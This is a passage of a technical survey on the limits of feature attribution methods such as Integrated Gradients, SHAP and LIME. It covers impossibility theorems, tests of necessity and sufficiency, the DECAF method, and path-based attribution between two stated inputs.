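Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user sees a feature's credit and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. For example, does the score rise or fall when the feature increases slightly? The main result rests on three assumptions:

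- The attribution method is complete.
- It is linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that agree near the input and differ elsewhere.

IG and SHAP satisfy the first two assumptions, and neural networks easily satisfy the third. Under these assumptions, no test based on the credit is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any such test, the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present and the worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

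The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and adds straight-line pieces further away until the credit has the desired value. In the one-feature case, suppose the score must fall with a slope of −1 between x = 0.9 and x = 1, and the credit must be 1. A line that rises from 0 to 1.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.9 gives this credit. Another model can have the same credit with a slope of +1 near the input. Any rule that infers this slope from the credit alone gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. With more features, each added piece changes the credits by its own attribution, because attribution is linear.

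The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people in practice. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues also plotted how often a test detected a behaviour against how often it gave a false alarm. For SHAP and IG, the curves were close to those for random guessing. Plain gradients did better in some settings but failed in others.

These experiments suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond contrived functions. The problem may be less common when the counterfactual is nearby, because a shorter path has less length outside the neighbourhood over which the model could behave differently. The theorem still applies if part of the path lies outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.

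Other papers prove different limits on attribution. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that for some models no attribution can both point to a successful change and vary continuously with the input. Suppose a model accepts anyone with x above 1 or below −1. The best advice is to increase x if it is slightly positive and decrease it if it is slightly negative, so the advice has to jump somewhere in between. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no single ranking of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information, can be faithful to all equally good models, because those models can rank the features differently.

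### When a slope is informative

Reporting the slope at the input instead has a similar weakness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone would allow. More precisely, they draw a finite random sample of inputs and ask whether the explanation rules out any set of predictions on that sample.

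For tabular data, the slope at an input is provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function or any polynomial, because one can bend such a function very close to the input to give it any slope there without changing its predictions on the sample. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even for sums of one-feature trees. All paths give the same attribution for these sums, so agreement between paths doesn't show that an attribution is informative.

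Knowing that a counterfactual gets a different label also rules out very little about how the model treats other inputs, unless the model is simple. Knowing the closest counterfactual is more useful, because every nearer input keeps the original label. But most search programs aren't guaranteed to find the closest one.

All these explanations become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose slope is bounded and can't change too fast. The same kind of limit helps a path attribution. If the slope can change by at most β per unit of x, the slope at the end of a segment of length h differs from the segment's average slope by at most βh/2. For the two scores above, β = 4 is enough:

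| What is known | Possible slope of f at 1 | Possible slope of g at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total credit from 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| Contribution from 0.9 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −1.0 to −0.6 |

The total doesn't even determine the sign of the slope, while the last step does for both models. This is a good reason to keep the steps, but a useful value of β is rarely known for a trained network, and no such limit holds at the kinks of a ReLU network.

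An explanation counts as informative if it excludes some behaviour even in a tiny region, which may be of no practical use. An uninformative explanation excludes no behaviour with certainty, but it could still be right about most of the models that people actually train.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Users may also want to know whether a feature was necessary for the prediction or sufficient for it. A feature's value is necessary if changing it alone would change the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the other features. Credits can't distinguish the two. In this example, both features go from 0 to 1:

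| | Both needed: x₁x₂ | Either enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to each feature, IG or Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score after resetting one feature to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IG credit to each in the first half of the path | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Each feature is necessary but not sufficient in the first model and sufficient but not necessary in the second, yet the total credits are identical. The separate steps differ here only because these two scores happen to rise at different points on the diagonal.

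*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that outputs yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For the input (1, 1), relative to (0, 0), x₁ accounts for 0.45 of the score and x₂ for 0.10 on every path. Yet both values are necessary for the yes, since lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 changes the output to no.

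They then tested this on 200 inputs from each of three datasets about income and credit. LIME and SHAP ranked the features, and two counterfactual programs, DiCE and one based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, searched for changes that would flip the prediction. To measure necessity, they let the programs change only one of the top three features. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the programs change all the others.

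On German Credit, changing one top feature produced a counterfactual in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time, but the comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against 17. The sufficiency result is more convincing. With a top feature held fixed, the programs still found counterfactuals in nearly every case, so that feature's value alone did not guarantee the prediction.

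Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often the counterfactuals changed them. On German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98 per cent of inputs. Some of this disagreement may arise because DiCE deliberately looks for varied counterfactuals. Scores from the Wachter program, which also generates counterfactuals, agreed better with those from LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's.

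The rankings agreed much better on Lending Club data, where one feature, the loan grade, dominates the predictions. For a hospital model with 222 features, LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated, and changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26 per cent of cases, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

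LIME and SHAP do not start from a particular counterfactual, so this study doesn't directly test attributions along a path to one. Such attributions would probably agree better with the counterfactual rankings, if only because an unchanged feature gets no credit on a straight path. They still wouldn't show which of the changed features were necessary. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that crediting features separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, so it assigns credit to groups instead.

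### Training support for intermediate inputs

The two conditions for faithfulness from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, outlined in the first section, make these limits more precise, because they apply only to a stated set of interventions. Let Δ be the observed change in the model's output and Δ̂ the change that the attribution predicts. The first condition, agreement, requires

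|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in the set, where ξ is the tolerance. If the only intervention is to change all features from one endpoint to the other, a complete path attribution satisfies this with ξ = 0. If the set also includes resetting single features, the IG credits for the toy score x₁x₂² need a tolerance of 2/3, because resetting x₁ lowers the score by 1 and its credit is only 1/3. For small changes near the input, the total credits may even predict the wrong direction, as they do for g.

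The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained or explicitly regularized on the inputs that define the attribution. For a path attribution, those inputs include the intermediate points as well as the endpoints. Two real X-rays satisfy the condition, but an equal blend of them generally doesn't. Blended language-model activations have the same problem.

A model can be trained on inputs like those along the path. Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, learns to reconstruct text in which random tokens are replaced by a mask. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so one could reveal a prompt token by token and divide the score change along that path among the tokens, using only the kinds of input the model was trained on. The paper uses a simpler method, which masks one token at a time and takes the resulting change in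 output as that token's attribution.

Masking "keys" shows what the model predicts without that word, whereas replacing it with "key" shows what the model predicts for a different sentence. Training support for one kind of change does not carry over to the other. Even with training support, the effects of masking two tokens separately can add up to more than the effect of masking both.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

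A strong response along a path can also mean different things. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, proposes a way to sort such responses after measuring them. The method takes an input and its counterfactual and reveals both gradually from the same uninformative starting point, such as a blurred image. At each stage t it records r(t), the difference between their scores, and compares it with the final difference d = r(1):

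- If d is large enough to matter, responses with the same sign as d count as evidence.
- Responses with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
- If d is below a chosen threshold, all the responses count as fragility.

The three amounts, averaged over the stages, sum to the average size of the response. They describe the pair of inputs as a whole and do not divide credit among pixels. For one-feature scores with the counterfactual and the starting point both at 0, the results are:

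| Score | Slope at 1 | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | −1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x² − 2x | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4x(1 − x) | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last score is the example from the first section with zero total attribution, and the fragility column shows that the model responded strongly along the path. But the second score is falling at x = 1, even though it has more evidence than the first and no contradiction. The method compares each stage with the starting point, so it doesn't measure slopes either.

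Lei You tested the method on 72 image classifiers, using photographs in which only the background changed. Among cases with nearly the same average response, the largest of the three components matched an independently measured behaviour 96.4 per cent of the time, against 35.0 per cent for response size alone. Size alone gives no basis for choosing between three categories, so that baseline could hardly have done better. The final difference d detected reliance on the background slightly better than evidence did (AUROC 0.960 against 0.930).

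Revealing the images patch by patch instead of sharpening each whole image at once raised the total response by nearly 80 per cent. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Rankings of the classifiers by evidence agreed fairly well between the two paths (correlations of 0.86 and 0.77 in two comparisons), but rankings by total response hardly agreed (0.17 and 0.26). Much of the apparent increase in response was therefore specific to the way the images were revealed. The method does not identify the cause of the fragility, which could reflect off-distribution inputs or a prediction close to a decision boundary.

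Intermediate stages helped most when the test used a different intervention from the explanation. On synthetic birds, where the test replaced body parts in another way, using nine stages raised the correlation with measured effects by 0.083 over using the final difference alone. On ImageNet, where the test and the explanation used the same patch deletion, the gain was 0.007.

### A finite change between two stated inputs

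Defenders of path attribution can reply that it was never meant to answer the question that the impossibility theorems show it fails to answer. In the opening example, a credit of 1 is correct for both models, because x accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1 in each. A rejected applicant who asks why another version of the form would have been accepted is asking about the difference between the two outcomes, and the slope at either form would explain it poorly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the similar point that people usually care about the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially, which a gradient predicts only if the model is roughly linear over that range.

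A result by Taimeskhanov and Garreau also supports this reading, since it shows that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. If a model always returns 5, none of its features affects the output, so each should get zero credit, but without a baseline completeness requires the credits to sum to 5. A credit therefore needs two stated inputs to have a clear meaning.

This reply is convincing for the total change but less so for its division between features, which still depends on the path when the features interact. It also does not justify using the credits as advice about smaller changes. For such advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs near the original. Many repeated runs are feasible for a small credit model but take a lot of compute for a large network. A narrow question may need very few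 runs. For example, one run of each of the opening example's two models is enough to find out what happens if x rises from 1 to 1.1. Model f returns 1.1 and model g returns 0.88.
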